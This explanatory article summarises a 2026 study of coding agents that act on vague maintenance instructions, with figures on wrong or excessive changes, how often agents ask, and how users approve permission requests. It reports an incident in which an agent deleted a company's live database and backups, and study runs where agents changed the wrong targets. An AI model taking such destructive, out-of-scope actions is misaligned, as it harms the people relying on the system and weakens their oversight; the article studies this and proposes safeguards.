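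People may also stop reading requests carefully. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of the proposed actions may be fine, so this doesn't prove that users approve without looking. In Anthropic's data, new users let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those who had used it 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising.

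A wrong guess can do far more harm than asking a question would. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which supplied software that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working on a task for the company's test system, but its instructions didn't limit it to that system. It deleted the live database and its backups.

To study such errors, the researchers gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch of a project, each worded in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a small test area or a shared live system. The vaguest wordings called the target something like "the old one" when several things matched that description. The agents could act without approval.

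Depending on the model and software, the agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs. The study's headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Vague targets hurt performance the most. When agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs with a precisely named target, but in only 8.6% of runs with the vaguest targets.

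How often an agent asked depended on the model and the software around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and 44.5% in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode but 31.8% in OpenAI's Codex software. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking questions explains the difference, though they didn't test this by adding or removing one.

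Under the expected-cost rule, an agent should be more willing to ask when a mistake would do more harm. These agents hardly adjusted, acting in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64% when it would affect a shared live system. The models were fairly small, and stronger ones might respond more to the stakes.

Until agents do so reliably, software could require confirmation for irreversible actions, as Ji and colleagues recommend. These interruptions might be rare, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For most other actions, an agent could state its assumption and continue, provided that someone reads the statement in time to correct the assumption.
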